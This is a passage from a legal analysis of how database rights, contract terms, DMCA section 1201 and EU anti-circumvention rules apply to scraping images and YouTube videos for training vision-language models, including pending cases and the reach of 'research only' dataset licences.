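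In January 2015 the Court of Justice held that those rights apply only to databases that the directive protects, either by copyright or by the separate database right, which covers databases whose contents took substantial investment to collect. If Ryanair's data had neither protection, the directive didn't limit what Ryanair's terms could forbid. The owner of an unprotected database can therefore be freer to restrict its users by contract than the owner of a protected one.

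Suppose a fine-tuner accepts the terms of a stock library with two million pictures and takes 25 of them. If the library has a database right, it can't forbid a lawful user to extract an insubstantial part, and 25 pictures will usually be insubstantial. If it has no protection as a database, a ban in its terms may hold. Weil's copyright in his own pictures applies either way. National law decides whether a footer notice forms a contract. The ruling doesn't settle that, because PR Aviation had ticked a box to accept the terms.

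Article 7 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes any contract term unenforceable if it conflicts with Article 3, the exception for text and data mining in research. It doesn't mention Article 4, the general mining exception that companies rely on. A university with lawful access to the stock library can therefore mine it for research despite a clause forbidding this, though the library may still take measures to keep its servers secure. A company that has accepted the same clause must obey it.

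The clause can also serve as a copyright opt-out. The agency's notice in Kneschke v LAION failed as an opt-out because software couldn't interpret it in 2021. But a contract doesn't have to be machine-readable, so the same wording could have bound a company whose employee had clicked to accept it. The agency, not Kneschke, would then have had the contract claim.

### Section 1201 and the YouTube videos

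A photographer has a stronger case if the scraper got past a technical barrier. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, distinguishes access controls, such as passwords, which keep people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which let people see a work but stop them from copying it. The section forbids selling tools designed to defeat either kind, but it forbids bypassing the barrier itself only for access controls.

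Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and courts have generally not required copyright registration. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act. If a company bypassed an access control to take 200 of Weil's unregistered photographs, and a court counted each download as one act, he could claim between $40,000 and $500,000. An ordinary infringement suit over unregistered pictures would usually bring him far less.

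These advantages help explain a series of suits over YouTube videos in multimodal datasets. Such datasets often contain only video addresses and text, just as LAION-5B contains only image addresses and text, so each developer has to download the files. YouTube lets anyone watch its videos but uses a "rolling cipher", which scrambles part of the address that a program needs to fetch the file. The plaintiffs say developers used software that unscrambles it.

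In *Chmura v. Snap* (2026), the plaintiff runs a small travel channel and says at least one of her videos is in HD-VILA-100M, a dataset of video clips and text. A separate group led by Ted Entertainment, which makes the h3h3 Productions videos, has sued several companies. Snap and Apple must both face its claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Judges also refused to dismiss suits by YouTube creators against ByteDance in October and Runway in November 2026. Most of these cases concern video generators, but a developer who downloads the same clips to train a VLM bypasses the same cipher.

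All these rulings assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The central dispute is whether the cipher controls access, since anyone can watch the videos. Udio, a music generator that Sony and other labels have sued, argued that the cipher only prevents copying, which would make bypassing it legal. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claim proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports that in Cordova v Huneault, a dispute between two YouTube creators, another judge reasoned that the cipher can control access to the video files even though anyone can watch the videos.

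Nvidia makes the best argument for developers. As Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation* summarises it, Congress left people free to get past copy controls so that they could make fair use of works. If every obstacle to downloading counts as an access control, that freedom largely disappears, and a developer can lose under section 1201 even if its training is fair use. Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff must link the circumvention to copyright infringement.

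The EU's equivalent is Article 6 of the 2001 Copyright Directive. It covers getting past copy controls as well as access controls, so Udio's argument would help much less in Europe. But it applies only to people who knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were getting past such a control. Researchers entitled to mine a work may not break the barrier themselves, but member states must make sure that the rightholder gives them access.

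### Does robots.txt, a login or a perturbation count?

Robots.txt does not count as a technical measure in the United States, according to the only ruling so far in an AI case. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented such a measure by ignoring its robots.txt files, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected this in December 2025 (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). The decision is hard to fault, because a crawler that ignores the file receives the page like any other visitor, without bypassing anything. The EU's definition also requires the measure to be effective, so robots.txt would probably fail there too, though site owners can still use it to reserve rights against data mining.

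Systems that detect and block bots are more contentious. Engelmayer treated SearchGuard as an access control, but in July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims in its separate case against SerpApi. According to Search Engine Journal, she held that blocking scrapers from search results that contain no copyrighted content does not protect copyright works. She allowed Google to try again over copyrighted pictures in its information panels. A photographer whose site blocks bots should have less trouble on this point, since nearly everything behind the block is a copyright work.

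A login is the clearest case, because a password is information a visitor must supply to reach the work. Guessing the password or bypassing the login is circumvention in both legal systems. US courts have disagreed about whether entering a genuine password without permission also counts, so the status of fake accounts is uncertain. A member who logs in normally and saves Berg's holiday album hasn't bypassed anything. The platform can sue that member for breaking its terms, but Berg has to turn to data-protection law.

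Pixel perturbations of the kind MMGuard adds are a poor fit for section 1201. They don't stop anyone from seeing or downloading the picture, so they aren't access controls. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Engelmayer, in the SearchGuard case, also distinguished controlling access to content from controlling what people do with it afterwards. A perturbation is meant to affect later use, which makes it closer to a copy control. But the altered file can still be copied, and copyright gives owners no separate right over how much a model learns. Even if a court accepted the perturbation as a copy control, a fine-tuner who removed it for private use would not violate section 1201, and only those who distribute removal tools would risk liability.

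The owner's argument is stronger in the EU, where the law protects measures meant to "prevent or restrict" unauthorised acts and mentions transforming the work as one method. Weil could say that he altered the portrait to restrict its use in training. A fine-tuner would reply that the alteration prevents no copying, and that a protection isn't effective if ordinary JPEG compression weakens it. If a script routinely shrinks every picture, its author may not know that any were protected. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, and it would be a poor basis for a case.

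Berg has a further difficulty with DP2-VL's noise, because anti-circumvention law protects copyright works. It could cover her selfies, since she took them, but not the portrait Weil took of her.

### What "research only" binds

A dataset's licence can bind a user who accepted it as a contract, for example by clicking a button before the download. It can also bind a user who needs the licence because the publisher holds copyright or a database right in the material and no exception applies. Otherwise, a "research only" restriction does not bind the user.

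The dataset's publisher enforces those terms, so a photographer whose pictures are in the dataset usually can't. A permissive licence like CommonPool's also doesn't protect the dataset's users from a photographer's claims, because it covers only the list of image links.

Weil is better off if he attaches the condition himself. If he publishes his pictures under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, anyone who copies them needs his permission, however many merged datasets the pictures have passed through. So a company can't escape the condition by saying it never saw the licence. But Creative Commons licences don't restrict what an exception or fair use already allows, so a company with a good fair-use defence can ignore the condition.

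Contract terms may not bind someone who gets the data secondhand. A company that downloads the merged FineVision collection has probably never accepted the research-only terms of the database that supplied the handwriting samples. It can still infringe any copyright in the samples, but a claim for breach of contract would be difficult. The same applies to the text that GPT-4 generated for LLaVA. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, and LLaVA's developers accepted those terms as customers. Someone who later downloads the dataset has made no such agreement with OpenAI unless the dataset's own licence passes on the restriction and they accept it.

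Restrictions are weaker still once training is over. Suppose a university fine-tunes a VLM on a research-only dataset and posts the weights for anyone to use. A company that builds a product on those weights never received the images. The dataset's publisher can complain to the university, but it has a claim against the company only if the company accepted the same restriction with the model or if the weights contain a copy of protected material.
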